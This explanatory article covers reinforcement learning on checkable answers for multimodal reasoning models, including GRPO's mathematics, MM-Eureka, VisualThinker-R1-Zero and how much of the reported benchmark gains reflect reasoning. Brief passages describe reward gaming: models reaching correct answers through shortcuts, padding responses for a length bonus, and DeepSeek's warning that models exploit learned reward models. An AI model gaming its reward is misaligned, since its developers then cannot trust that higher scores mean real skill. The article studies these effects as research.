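# Training multimodal models to reason by reinforcement learning on correct answers, and what to do when no correct answer is known

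## What it means to train a multimodal model to reason from scratch

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images as well as text as input, and sometimes audio or video. For example, a student can photograph a geometry problem, ask for the missing length, and get back some working and an answer. Since early 2025, researchers have often trained such models on problems of this kind using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a question several times, a program compares each final answer with the known correct one, and training makes the attempts with correct answers more likely. If the model was not first trained to imitate worked solutions, researchers say it learns to reason "from scratch" and call the method zero-RL.

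"From scratch" is slightly exaggerated, because reinforcement learning starts with a model already trained on trillions of tokens (words, pieces of words and their visual counterparts). Some of the reasoning that seems newly learned may have been present before reinforcement learning began, so the model's components and earlier training data matter.

### How a picture gets into a language model

Most of these models have three parts: an image encoder, a connector and a language model. A typical example is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL family, which experimenters often use as a starting point. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the encoder cuts an image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a list of numbers, called a feature vector, for each square. The connector, a small neural network with two layers, turns each group of four neighbouring squares into one vector of the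 same length as the vectors that stand for words. A diagram of 560 by 420 pixels therefore makes 1,200 squares and ends up as 300 vectors. Little of the machinery after that is specific to vision. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the image vectors go into the language model's context like the vector of any other token.

What comes out is text only. Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, write the task down in a form that fits nearly all such models. With $v$ for the visual vectors, $x$ for the words of the question and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of the response,

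$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid v, x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid v, x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

The model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend on the image $v$, the question and everything written so far. But the formula does not require the response to depend on $v$. If the question's wording is enough to guess the answer, a model can do well while the image has almost no influence on what it writes.

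(Some developers bring images in early, while the language model is still in pretraining, or drop the separate encoder altogether. Shapourian and colleagues say that early mixing promises a tighter fit between the two kinds of input, but that it needs far more image-text data and can destabilize training.)

### What the model has seen before reinforcement learning

Shapourian and colleagues list four usual steps. Developers pretrain the image encoder, train the connector to fit an existing language model (usually with everything else frozen), train all the parts together on example instructions and responses, and finally apply reinforcement learning. Many teams add a long stretch of joint pretraining on images and text between the second and third steps. Alibaba's Qwen team did so for the successor family, Qwen3-VL. They trained the connector alone on 67 billion tokens, then the whole model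 on about 2.1 trillion more (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

This pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text plausibly but doesn't reliably answer what someone asks. Supervised training on example responses (about 1.2 million for Qwen3-VL, a third without images) teaches it to do so, and the result is called an instruct model.

For the versions of Qwen3-VL meant to reason at length, the developers also prepared a cold start, which is supervised training on long worked solutions before any reinforcement learning. About half the problems included images. The developers discarded every visual mathematics problem that a text-only model could solve. According to *V-Zero* (2026), an earlier system called Vision-R1 also uses a cold start, with multimodal reasoning examples, and this makes simple rewards for format and result effective.

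Zero-RL leaves the cold start out. People disagree, mostly without saying so, about what else it leaves out.

In the strict sense, training from scratch means starting reinforcement learning directly from a base model. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*, using the two-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL base model, which at first tended to answer questions with HTML code. They compare their work with three other attempts from the time, all of which started from instruct models. Those attempts also count as training from scratch in a looser sense, because the models were not given a cold start. Meng, Du and colleagues (2025) call their starting points "base models" in *MM-Eureka*, although these are instruct versions of Qwen2.5-VL. Other recipes fall between the two senses. One recipe in *Mage-VL* (2026) trains the model on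 text-only mathematics and code instructions, skips instruction training with images, and goes straight to reinforcement learning on multimodal problems. Training then reached its best point after 2,175 steps, compared with 4,415 for the paper's standard recipe.

A model that writes careful step-by-step solutions after reinforcement learning may have learned to do so from the reward, or it may have already picked up the style from example responses. Starting from a base model makes the second explanation less likely.

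Starting from a base model does not rule out earlier exposure to worked examples. Qwen3-VL's pretraining data include over 60 million school and undergraduate exercises, with solutions that the developers put into standard formats such as step-by-step lists. They also include over 12 million long worked solutions that a strong reasoning model generated for problems with images. A base model trained on these data has seen far more worked examples than a typical cold start supplies. For recent models, "no worked examples" is therefore a rather weak claim, because it describes only the stage just before reinforcement learning.

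### One question and its reward

*Inter-GPS* (Lu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) includes a collection of geometry problems from American high-school textbooks, and one of them shows what the reward depends on. Its full text is "Find y. Round to the nearest tenth." Everything else is in the diagram, which shows a triangle ABC with a line BD perpendicular to side AC. The diagram labels side AB 32, the angle at C 54°, and BD y, and it marks AB and BC as equal.

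That last mark does the work. It makes BC 32 as well, so BDC is a right triangle whose longest side is 32, and

$$y = 32 \sin 54^\circ \approx 25.9.$$

The reference answer (some papers say "ground truth"), which training treats as correct, is 25.9. Each of the three wrong options matches a recognizable mistake. Using the cosine gives 18.8, multiplying by the tangent gives 44.0, and dividing by the tangent gives 23.2.

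The verifier checks whether a response's answer matches the reference answer. It can be a model, but in mathematics it is usually a short program. Meng and colleagues instruct their model to put its final answer in a marked box, and a tool called Math-Verify extracts the contents and compares them with the reference. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. They add half a point if the response follows the required layout, with the reasoning before the answer.

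The 1 or 0 is an outcome reward because it depends only on the final answer. *Reinforced MLLM* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, contrasts it with a process reward, which scores the intermediate steps. Process rewards carry more information, but they require a reliable judgment of each step, which is hard to automate. Outcome rewards are popular mostly because they need only an answer key.

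They don't measure whether a response read the triangle correctly. A response that reads the diagram perfectly but rounds to 25.8 earns nothing for correctness. A response that never notices the equal sides, and just multiplies the only length shown by the sine of the only angle shown, gets 25.9 and the full reward. Picking one of the four options at random also earns the full reward a quarter of the time. Meng and colleagues trained only on fill-in-the-blank problems to reduce such lucky guesses, but a response that misses the equal sides can still be rewarded.

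### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

This approach comes from work on text-only models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a model named DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek took a large base model and, without any supervised training, applied reinforcement learning with GRPO, an algorithm that scores each response against other responses to the same question. The reward depended only on the correctness of the answer and the layout of the response. The developers suspected that human examples might limit the model by tying it to human ways of working.

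During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Accuracy reached 86.7% when the model answered each problem many times and only its most common answer counted. Responses also grew much longer, although the reward did not depend on length.

The "aha moment" drew particular attention. An intermediate version of the model was solving an equation with nested square roots. After squaring both sides twice and reaching a fourth-degree polynomial, it stopped and wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then reworked the problem from the beginning. DeepSeek found that the word "wait" had suddenly become more frequent in such passages during training, and took this as a sign that the model had developed the habit of re-examining its work without anyone teaching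 it to.

DeepSeek reports in an appendix to the same paper that the base model's pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and hence many traces of reasoning, along with web pages containing answers that OpenAI's models had written. According to DeepSeek, this exposure let the base model produce plausible candidate solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen the good ones. The rise in accuracy is real either way, but this explanation seems better supported than the idea that reinforcement learning created reasoning from nothing.

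R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning and was hard to read, so the company went back to a cold start with thousands of examples for the released model, DeepSeek-R1. The first checkpoint after that change fell to 59.0% on the competition problems, which DeepSeek attributes to the small size of the cold-start set. Later rounds of training brought the final model to 79.8%. The work still spread quickly, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher who calls the model "quite influential".

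Researchers wanted to repeat this with images partly because many problems, such as reading a scientific diagram or solving a geometry exercise, cannot be done properly without the picture, as Meng and colleagues point out. Good worked solutions for such problems were scarce, and some existing collections relied on answers from GPT-4o that nobody could guarantee were correct. If rewarding correct answers was enough, researchers would need only an answer key. They were also curious whether the aha moment would appear again in a model that had to interpret images as well as calculate, but most early attempts did not find it.

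### The recurring test sets

Five collections of questions come up again and again in this work.

*MathVista* (Lu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gathers 6,141 questions on charts, diagrams, puzzles and photographs from 31 datasets, and most papers report results on a 1,000-question subset called testmini. Many older questions repeated in words what the picture showed, so *MathVerse* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents each of its 2,612 problems in six versions, which move the information step by step from the text into the diagram. Some models of the time scored about five points higher with the diagram removed. Geometry3K, the source of the triangle above, has 3,002 textbook problems, fewer than 1% of which can be solved without the diagram. MMK12, which Meng and colleagues compiled from Chinese textbooks and examination papers, has 15,616 mathematics problems for training and 2,000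 multiple-choice questions for testing, split evenly between mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. CV-Bench, from *Cambrian-1* (2024), involves hardly any mathematics. Its 2,638 questions ask where objects are in relation to each other, how many there are, and which is nearer to the camera or to another object.

These sets are useful for comparing ways of training small models, but they are a poor measure of the limits of current systems. The crowdworkers Lu, Bansal and colleagues recruited in 2023 scored 60.3% on MathVista, and the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored 68.2% before Meng and colleagues trained it.

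### Two questions

Rewarding correct answers can teach a model different things, depending on what it needs in order to earn the reward. A higher score on a visual test may therefore not mean that the model has become better at reading images, as the triangle suggests. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained models with no visual information and then tested them with the images restored. At three billion parameters, the models still showed roughly half of the improvement that training on real images gives, and at seven billion, nearly four fifths. But on a task where the model had to find a target in a crowded scene, training on blank images produced essentially none of the gain.

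Unlike textbook exercises, most questions that people ask about photographs come without an answer key. The survey by Zhou, Qiu and colleagues notes that the field has relied mainly on problems with checkable answers and neglected the rest. A second model can assign the reward in place of fixed rules, but DeepSeek warned in 2025 that the model in training may then find shortcuts that raise its score, and that the risk grows as training continues. Researchers have still tried to do without answer keys. The subtitle of *V-Zero*, for example, describes self-improvement in multimodal reasoning "with Zero Annotation".

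## How a checked answer changes the model

In the setup that Meng and colleagues use, each training step begins with 128 questions like the triangle problem, and the model writes eight responses to each. It draws every token at random from its own probabilities, so the eight responses differ, and some may reach 25.9 without identifying the equal sides. The verifier then checks all eight answers, and three of them might match the correct one.

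### From rewards to advantages

The rewards are now three 1s and five 0s. GRPO converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage, which measures how far it lies above or below the average of its own group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of responses in the group and "std" is the standard deviation of their rewards. With three correct out of eight, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625} \approx 0.484$. Each correct response gets $(1 - 0.375)/0.484 \approx +1.29$, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.375)/0.484 \approx -0.77$. (These values become +1.21 and −0.72 in software that divides by $G-1$ when it computes the standard deviation.) Training then makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If only one response had been correct, it would have received +2.65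 and the other seven −0.38, so training reinforces a correct response more strongly when fewer others in the group are correct.

The update is computed the same way wherever the 1s and 0s come from. For example, a program could give a 1 to each answer that matches the model's own most common answer and a 0 to the rest.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper on text-only mathematics, introduced GRPO as a replacement for proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO also compares each reward with an expected reward, but it estimates the expected reward with a second network, typically about as large as the model itself. That network takes a lot of memory, and it is hard to train because it has to predict the outcome at every token while the reward arrives only at the last one. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which requires the model to generate several responses to every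 question.

Meng and colleagues' extra half point for layout goes into the same formula. If all eight responses earn it, the rewards become 1.5 and 0.5, the mean rises by half a point to 0.875, and the standard deviation stays at 0.484. The advantages are again +1.29 and −0.77, so the format reward has no effect. It matters only when some responses in a group have the right layout and others don't, and then it can matter a lot. If all eight answers are wrong but four responses have the right layout, the rewards are four 0.5s and four 0s, and the model learns only layout from that group. The advantages are +1 and −1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between half a point and a whole one.

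This probably explains why the model learns the format early. Zhou and colleagues, who gave a full point for following the desired format, found that their model learned it quickly. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report on two larger multimodal models, recommends teaching the format fully during the cold start, which isn't possible in zero-RL because it has no cold start.

### The update itself

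A second formula turns advantages into new weights. It has lasted well: *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026), a recent paper on multimodal training, still takes the *DeepSeekMath* version as its starting point. Every token of every response gets a value,

$$J_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}.$$

Training averages these values over the tokens of each response, then over the $G$ responses and all the questions in the batch, and adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to increase the result. The $i$-th response is $o_i$, and $t$ counts through its tokens. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ measures how much the probability of one token has changed since the model wrote it:

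$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid v,x,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid v,x,o_{i,<t})}.$$

The numerator is the token's probability under the current weights, given the image $v$, the question $x$ and the earlier tokens $o_{i,<t}$. The denominator is its probability under the weights that produced the response. At the first update the two are equal, so the ratio is 1.

"Clip" keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that the developers choose. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, making a token in a correct response more likely improves the objective only until the token has become 20% more likely. For a token in a wrong response, the improvement stops once the token has become 20% less likely. This limits how far one batch of eight lucky or unlucky attempts can move the model.

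The minimum does not stop the term $\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i$ from falling without limit when a token in a wrong response becomes much more likely, perhaps because the same token also appears in correct responses. Meng and colleagues found that a large ratio with a negative advantage caused spikes in the loss. They therefore cap the ratio at 3, so an advantage of −0.77 contributes at worst about −2.3.

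The last term is the penalty for drifting from the starting model. It compares the current model with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning:

$$D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1,$$

with both probabilities taken at the same token. This estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when the models agree. A token that has become twice as likely costs about 0.19, and one that has become half as likely costs about 0.31. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much this counts. *DeepSeekMath* and Zhou and colleagues both used 0.04, while Meng and colleagues used 0.001 or left the penalty out.

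The advantage $\hat A_i$ has no subscript $t$, so every token in a response gets the same advantage. The triangle response that missed the equal sides receives +1.29 on each token, including the tokens that made no use of the diagram. *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a nonsensical response reaches the right answer by chance and training makes all of it more likely. The effect of pure luck should average out over many questions, because bad reasoning succeeds less often than good reasoning, but this won't remove a shortcut that works reliably, as it does on this triangle.

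How large is the resulting step? Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work it out for rewards of 1 and 0, leaving aside clipping and the drift penalty. Write $s_i$ for the direction in which the weights would have to move to make response $i$ more likely. If $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct, then

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat A_i s_i=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

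where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average directions for the correct and the wrong responses. The model moves toward what the correct responses have in common and away from what the wrong ones have in common, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ scales the step. For eight responses it is 0.5 with four correct, 0.48 with three and 0.33 with one.

A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so the scale becomes $\sigma^2$. This is 0.25 with four correct answers and 0.11 with one, so very hard and very easy questions lose influence. Bay and Yearick simulated both rules on 6,000 artificial questions, each with its own single adjustable parameter. The hardest quarter of the questions reached a 99% success rate with the division and 88% without it. A language model is much more complicated because its questions share weights, but the direction of the effect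 follows from the formula.

### Groups that produce no update

With $k=0$ or $k=8$, the scale is zero. The eight responses are all wrong or all right, so every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and there are no better responses to move toward or worse ones to move away from. Only the drift penalty still contributes to the update.

Suppose that the model solves a question with probability $p$ on each independent attempt. All $G$ attempts succeed with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, so the group contains both outcomes with probability

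$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

For eight responses, this probability is 99% at $p=0.5$, about 57% at $p=0.1$ and about 8% at $p=0.01$. Larger groups raise it. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question, which gives 47% at $p=0.01$. But at $p=0$ the probability is zero for every group size, so the method needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, which is why the pretraining described earlier matters.

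The waste is large in practice. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 text-only problems that an eight-billion-parameter Llama model had attempted 64 times each. At a group size of eight, 44% of the problems would give no signal. The model got about 4% of the problems wrong on all 64 attempts and 7% right on all 64.

The share of questions that give a usable signal tends to fall as training goes on, because the model starts getting some questions right every time and others wrong every time. In *VL-Rethinker*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and saw that share fall from about 40% to below 20% within 256 updates. *Skywork R1V2* (2025) reports a fall from about 60% to under 40% on another multimodal model.

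Meng and colleagues compared their 32-billion-parameter model before and after training, with eight responses to each mathematics question in the MMK12 test set. The model improved a good deal on questions it had originally answered correctly at least once, but the number of questions with no correct response hardly changed. They suggest that training improved the model's use of knowledge it already had but could not supply knowledge it lacked. The result fits the zero advantage on all-wrong training groups, but that cannot be the direct cause because these were test questions. Training on easier questions could have carried over to the ones the model had never answered correctly, but mostly it did not.

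*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) examines a partial solution to this problem, which is to score each response against a fixed value instead of the group's average. A wrong response then gets a negative advantage even if the whole group is wrong. On average, these updates raise the chance that at least one of $G$ responses is correct, but this effect shrinks along with $p$. Making eight wrong answers less likely gives the model very little information about which answer is right.

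### MM-Eureka

MM-Eureka is an example of these pieces both working together and failing. To build it, Meng and colleagues trained the 7- and 32-billion-parameter instruct versions of Qwen2.5-VL on MMK12, a set of problems with verified answers.

Their main addition is an online filter. After the model writes eight responses to a question, the filter drops the question if all eight are right or all eight are wrong. The remaining questions go into a buffer, and the weights change only when the buffer is full. In a comparison run without the filter, accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply to near zero, and the responses became much shorter.

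This is puzzling, because the filter removes only unanimous groups, which add nothing to the update. Wang and colleagues suggest that when most groups in a batch are unanimous, the update depends on only a few questions and becomes erratic. *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) also lists unanimous groups among the causes of instability. But training without the filter does not always collapse. In *Where Groups Split* (2026), Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues kept every group while training a small text-only model, although more than half of the groups were unanimous. Accuracy reached 37.7%, compared with 38.5% when they replaced the unanimous groups with new ones. The filter may matter more with images, or with Meng and colleagues' settings.

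It was not enough for the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters. Accuracy on the training questions would suddenly drop to almost nothing, usually just after a sharp rise in the ratio $\rho$, and the model also got worse at geometry. Meng and colleagues responded by splitting training into two stages. The first uses the roughly 15,000 MMK12 problems and no drift penalty, which saves computation and lets the model change freely. The second uses about 2,000 problems from Geometry3K and a drift penalty of 0.001. When they ran the second stage without the penalty, the ratio fluctuated wildly and the model collapsed again, which is fairly direct evidence that the penalty helps keep training stable.

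The geometry score on MathVista fell from 74.0 before training to 56.7 after the first stage, then rose to 70.2 after the second. This partial recovery probably came more from the geometry problems than from the penalty, though both changed at once.

The full results include three more test sets: MathVision, which emphasizes abstract visual problems; OlympiadBench, which has competition problems; and WeMath, which is multiple-choice.

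| Test set | 7B before | 7B after | 32B before | 32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 74.8 |
| MathVerse | 47.9 | 50.3 | 49.9 | 56.5 |
| MathVision | 25.4 | 26.9 | 40.1 | 34.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 20.2 | 20.1 | 30.0 | 35.9 |
| WeMath | 62.1 | 66.1 | 69.1 | 73.4 |
| MMK12 | 53.6 | 64.5 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Most scores rise, but the larger model's MathVision score falls by almost six points. Some of these changes may come from differences in testing, because Meng and colleagues mostly took the "before" scores from official reports. When they tested the untrained 32-billion-parameter model on MathVista themselves, it scored 71.7 instead of 74.7, which makes the gain from training 3.1 points rather than 0.1.

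The smaller model was trained only on mathematics, but on MMK12 it gained 10.8 points in physics, 8.8 in chemistry and about 11 in biology, close to its 12.8 in mathematics. When Meng and colleagues used supervised training on the same problems, the average score was 57.7 with answers alone and 57.1 with worked solutions, compared with 64.5 for reinforcement learning. Almost all of the supervised gain was outside mathematics.

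### Choosing better questions

Filtering out responses wastes the compute used to generate them. Wang and colleagues fill the gaps in a batch with earlier responses that had large advantages. *MMR1* (Leng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) picks promising questions before the model generates responses.

One method estimates the model's success rate $P$ on each training question and computes $P(1-P)$, the variance of a reward that is 1 or 0. This variance is largest at $P=0.5$ and zero when the model always fails or always succeeds. The method adds a smaller term for how much the responses differ in wording, since varied attempts are more likely to end in varied results. It samples half of each batch with probability proportional to this combined score and the other half at random from the whole training set. It recomputes the scores every 35 steps as the model changes.

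Leng and colleagues also prove that the expected improvement from one small step on a question is at least a constant times the question's reward variance. The proof assumes that a question with high variance also has a large gradient. That assumption is already most of what one would want to know, so the theorem supports the intuition but adds little to it.

The measured benefit is small. A three-billion-parameter model averaged 51.8 over five test sets with ordinary GRPO and 52.9 with the selected questions. Other settings of the method, which Leng and colleagues tested with fewer responses per question, averaged between 50.9 and 52.3. (None of this is zero-RL, because their model first went through a cold start with about 1.6 million examples.)

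Such scores describe only the current model, which is a weakness. Ellison and colleagues point out that of two questions with the same success rate, one can become solvable while the other becomes too easy to be useful. They first run a short trial on 512 questions, then measure which questions in the whole set moved from all wrong answers to a mix of right and wrong ones, and favour those in the main run. On text-only mathematics, this raised the share of mixed groups from 45.8% to 60.7% and accuracy from 37.7% to 39.5%. The trial used about 15% as many responses as the main run.

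### One response per question

Groups are wasteful, but they provide an average to compare each reward with. With a single response, that average is the response's own reward, so the advantage is always zero and training needs a different baseline. In *Stable and Efficient Single-Rollout RL for Multimodal Reasoning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) keep a running estimate of the model's success rate on each question, giving older attempts less weight. They subtract this estimate from the new reward and then normalize over the whole batch.

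Training on a single response per question had worked for text-only models, but the multimodal version collapsed. With the plain single-response method, the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL's average score over five test sets fell from 44.6 to 41.1, while GRPO raised it to 47.4. At seven billion parameters, the single-response method gained one point and GRPO gained 3.5. A supplement to the conference version, *Stable and Efficient Single-Rollout RL for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026), reports the same decline when an existing text-only method was applied to the seven-billion-parameter model. The paper attributes the decline to the extra variability that images bring, which is plausible, but a comparison with other people's text-only results cannot isolate the images as the cause. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025) reports a milder form of the problem, in which multimodal training with groups of responses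 becomes less stable as the groups get smaller.

During the collapse, the model's entropy fell steeply. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so a low value means it writes nearly the same thing every time and has stopped exploring. The drift penalty was active throughout but did not prevent this. Adding a bonus to the advantage at tokens where the model was uncertain did. Liu and colleagues call the result MSSR. It averaged 49.5 at three billion parameters and 58.6 at seven billion, compared with 47.4 and 56.3 for GRPO. It also reached GRPO's final accuracy on held-out questions in half as many steps. Both methods used 2,048 responses per step, but MSSR generated one for each of 2,048 questions, while GRPO generated eight for each of 256.

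Encouraging uncertainty does not always help, however. In *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, whose method uses groups, entropy rose out of control before each collapse, and the remedy was to penalize entropy. The GLM developers added a term to encourage diversity but removed it after the model began to produce garbled text.

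## What happens when training starts from a base model

MM-Eureka's final models started from instruct models, whereas Zhou and colleagues applied GRPO directly to the Qwen2-VL base model. They called the result VisualThinker-R1-Zero and presented it as the first multimodal model to reproduce R1-Zero's growing response length and "aha moment". Accuracy on CV-Bench rose from 31.38% to 59.47%.

Higher accuracy, longer responses and better reasoning don't have to occur together. A model can get more answers right without writing more, and longer responses don't necessarily contain better reasoning.

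### VisualThinker-R1-Zero

Zhou and colleagues trained the model on the questions about still scenes from SAT, a set of 218,000 question-answer pairs generated with a photo-realistic physics engine. These questions are similar in kind to those in CV-Bench. The prompt described an assistant that thinks before answering and ended with "Let me solve this step by step" and a marker that opens the reasoning, so the model only had to continue. The model earned one point for a correct answer and another for following the required format.

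Training ran for 1,500 steps on four GPUs, with eight responses per question and a limit of 700 tokens per response. Zhou and colleagues found that responses grew longer only with a high limit.

Responses first got shorter because the reward soon suppressed the HTML code that the base model produced. They then lengthened steadily as accuracy on CV-Bench rose. The model also began to reconsider its conclusions. One response stated that a bed was not above a doorway, then continued, "But wait! I can think of something else." The published example ends there, so it doesn't show whether reconsidering improved the answer.

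### How much of the gain is a readable answer

The headline gain looks less impressive when the scores are split by question type. Scores are in percent. "Supervised" means training on the same SAT questions with their answers, and "RL" means reinforcement learning.

| Question type | Base | Base + supervised | Base + RL | Instruct | Instruct + RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 54.7 | 60.0 | 59.6 | 45.4 | 69.5 |
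| Position | 22.5 | 68.9 | 66.8 | 68.9 | 61.8 |
| Depth | 0.2 | 55.0 | 54.2 | 58.7 | 66.5 |
| Distance | 31.7 | 45.8 | 56.7 | 51.7 | 65.5 |
| All | 31.4 | 57.8 | 59.5 | 55.6 | 66.0 |

The base model got 0.16% of the depth questions right. Each of these questions names two objects and asks which is closer to the camera, so guessing would score about 50%. On VSR, a test of whether statements about the positions of objects are true, the base model scored zero. Poor visual perception can't explain scores so far below chance. The model was almost certainly failing to give an answer that the scoring program could read.

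Position, depth and distance questions all have two options, so if the base model had kept its counting score and guessed on everything else, it would have scored about 51% overall. By this rough calculation, around 20 of the 28 points could have come from learning to name one of the options. About half of the remaining eight points come from position questions, while the trained model's depth score is barely better than guessing.

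Even eight points may overstate the gain. The instruct version of the same model scored 55.6% before any reinforcement learning, so the base model could probably do better than chance once it answered in a readable form. Reinforcement learning brought the base model only about four points above the instruct version's score.

The lead over supervised training is also small, at 43 questions, and all of it comes from the distance questions, where the supervised model scored below 50%. Supervised training did slightly better on the other three types. The gap on VSR looks much larger, 62.3% against 35.8%, but here too the supervised model scored below chance, which suggests some of its answers were unreadable or heavily biased toward one option. On a third test, BLINK, the two models were less than a point apart.

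The training was still useful. A reward on the final answer taught a model to answer questions about pictures instead of writing HTML, without any worked solutions. But the 28-point rise is mostly weak evidence about reasoning.

### Higher accuracy with trivial reasoning

Zhou and colleagues also applied GRPO to the instruct version, which reached 66.03% accuracy, higher than VisualThinker-R1-Zero. Most of its improvement came from counting, while its position score fell by seven points. Its responses became much shorter early in training and stayed short.

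The model's written reasoning had almost no content. When asked whether a box or a desk was nearer to the camera, the model wrote that it would measure the distance to each object, then answered "box". That sentence would fit any question of this type and contains nothing about the picture, so it doesn't explain why the answer became more accurate.

To find out where the improvement came from, Zhou and colleagues froze parts of the model during training. Accuracy reached 68.3% with the image encoder frozen and 65.4% with the language model frozen, compared with 63.6% when they trained everything. Responses stayed short and trivial in all three runs. With the language model frozen, training could change only the image vectors it received, yet accuracy still rose by almost ten points. Some of that gain may come from better reading of the image, but altered vectors can also steer a frozen language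 model toward a different style of answer.

(The 63.6% run appears to use the same setup as the 66.03% run. If so, repeating a run can shift the score by more than the 1.6 points that separate reinforcement learning from supervised training on the base model.)

### Paying the model to write more

Zhou and colleagues tested whether longer responses lead to better reasoning by rewarding the instruct model with an extra 0.001 points for every token. Responses became much longer, but accuracy hardly changed. When asked where a giraffe was relative to a person, the model listed the places where the giraffe was not and repeated itself until it reached the token limit.

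The small bonus can do this much damage because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which amplifies the bonus as it does the format reward. Suppose all eight responses are correct and well laid out, but four are 100 tokens long and four are 150. Without the bonus, every advantage would be zero. With it, the rewards differ by 0.05, and the advantages become −1 for the shorter responses and +1 for the longer ones. These are the same advantages as if four answers had been wrong and four right, but here the model learns only to write more.

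Responses can also grow longer without a length bonus, because the version of GRPO that Zhou and colleagues used averages over the tokens of each response. A wrong response with an advantage of −0.77 contributes −0.0077 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only −0.0011 if it has 700. Training therefore discourages long wrong responses less per token than short wrong ones. Among correct responses, the averaging favours short ones. The lengthening in VisualThinker-R1-Zero may still reflect useful reasoning, but the increase in length alone can't establish that.

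### Other early attempts

In *R1-V*, one of the first and cheapest attempts, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the instruct version of the two-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL to count objects in CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. After 100 steps, accuracy on a counting test with a different style of scene rose from 48.0% to 82.5%. Training took half an hour on eight GPUs and cost $2.62. In a separate write-up, they report that reinforcement learning generalized better than supervised training to unfamiliar data, while supervised training sometimes did better on data like the training set.

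The R1-V project advertised an aha moment for less than $3, but Zhou and colleagues and Meng and colleagues both list it among the attempts that produced neither longer responses nor an aha moment. The model still improved at counting, and counting a few objects may not require long responses.

The first version of *MM-Eureka*, from March 2025, includes a run closer to R1-Zero. Meng and colleagues started from the pretrained 38-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 and trained it on about 9,300 school mathematics problems with no drift penalty. They used a method similar to GRPO, but compared each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses and did not divide by the standard deviation. They gave correct layout a full point instead of the half point they used for instruct models, because the pretrained model was worse at following instructions.

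| Test set | Pretrained 38B | After RL | Instruct 38B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 60.9 | 64.2 | 71.9 |
| MathVerse | 44.8 | 48.9 | 49.4 |
| MathVision | 27.6 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.7 | 37.3 | 29.3 |
| School mathematics | 38.2 | 46.4 | 37.2 |
| Average | 40.0 | 44.7 | 43.9 |

This gain is smaller than the one on CV-Bench but easier to believe. The pretrained model already averaged 40.0, so it was giving readable answers to many questions, and it scored slightly higher than the instruct model on school mathematics. Learning the format may still account for some of the improvement. Response length dipped at first, probably while the model was learning the format, and then rose with the reward.

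The same training failed on the pretrained eight-billion-parameter model. Its reward hardly rose and its response length fluctuated. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the model's size, which is hard to reconcile with Zhou and colleagues' success at two billion parameters. The type of question may matter more. When a model guesses between two options, nearly every group of eight responses includes both right and wrong answers, while a weak model can fail a fill-in-the-blank mathematics problem all eight times.

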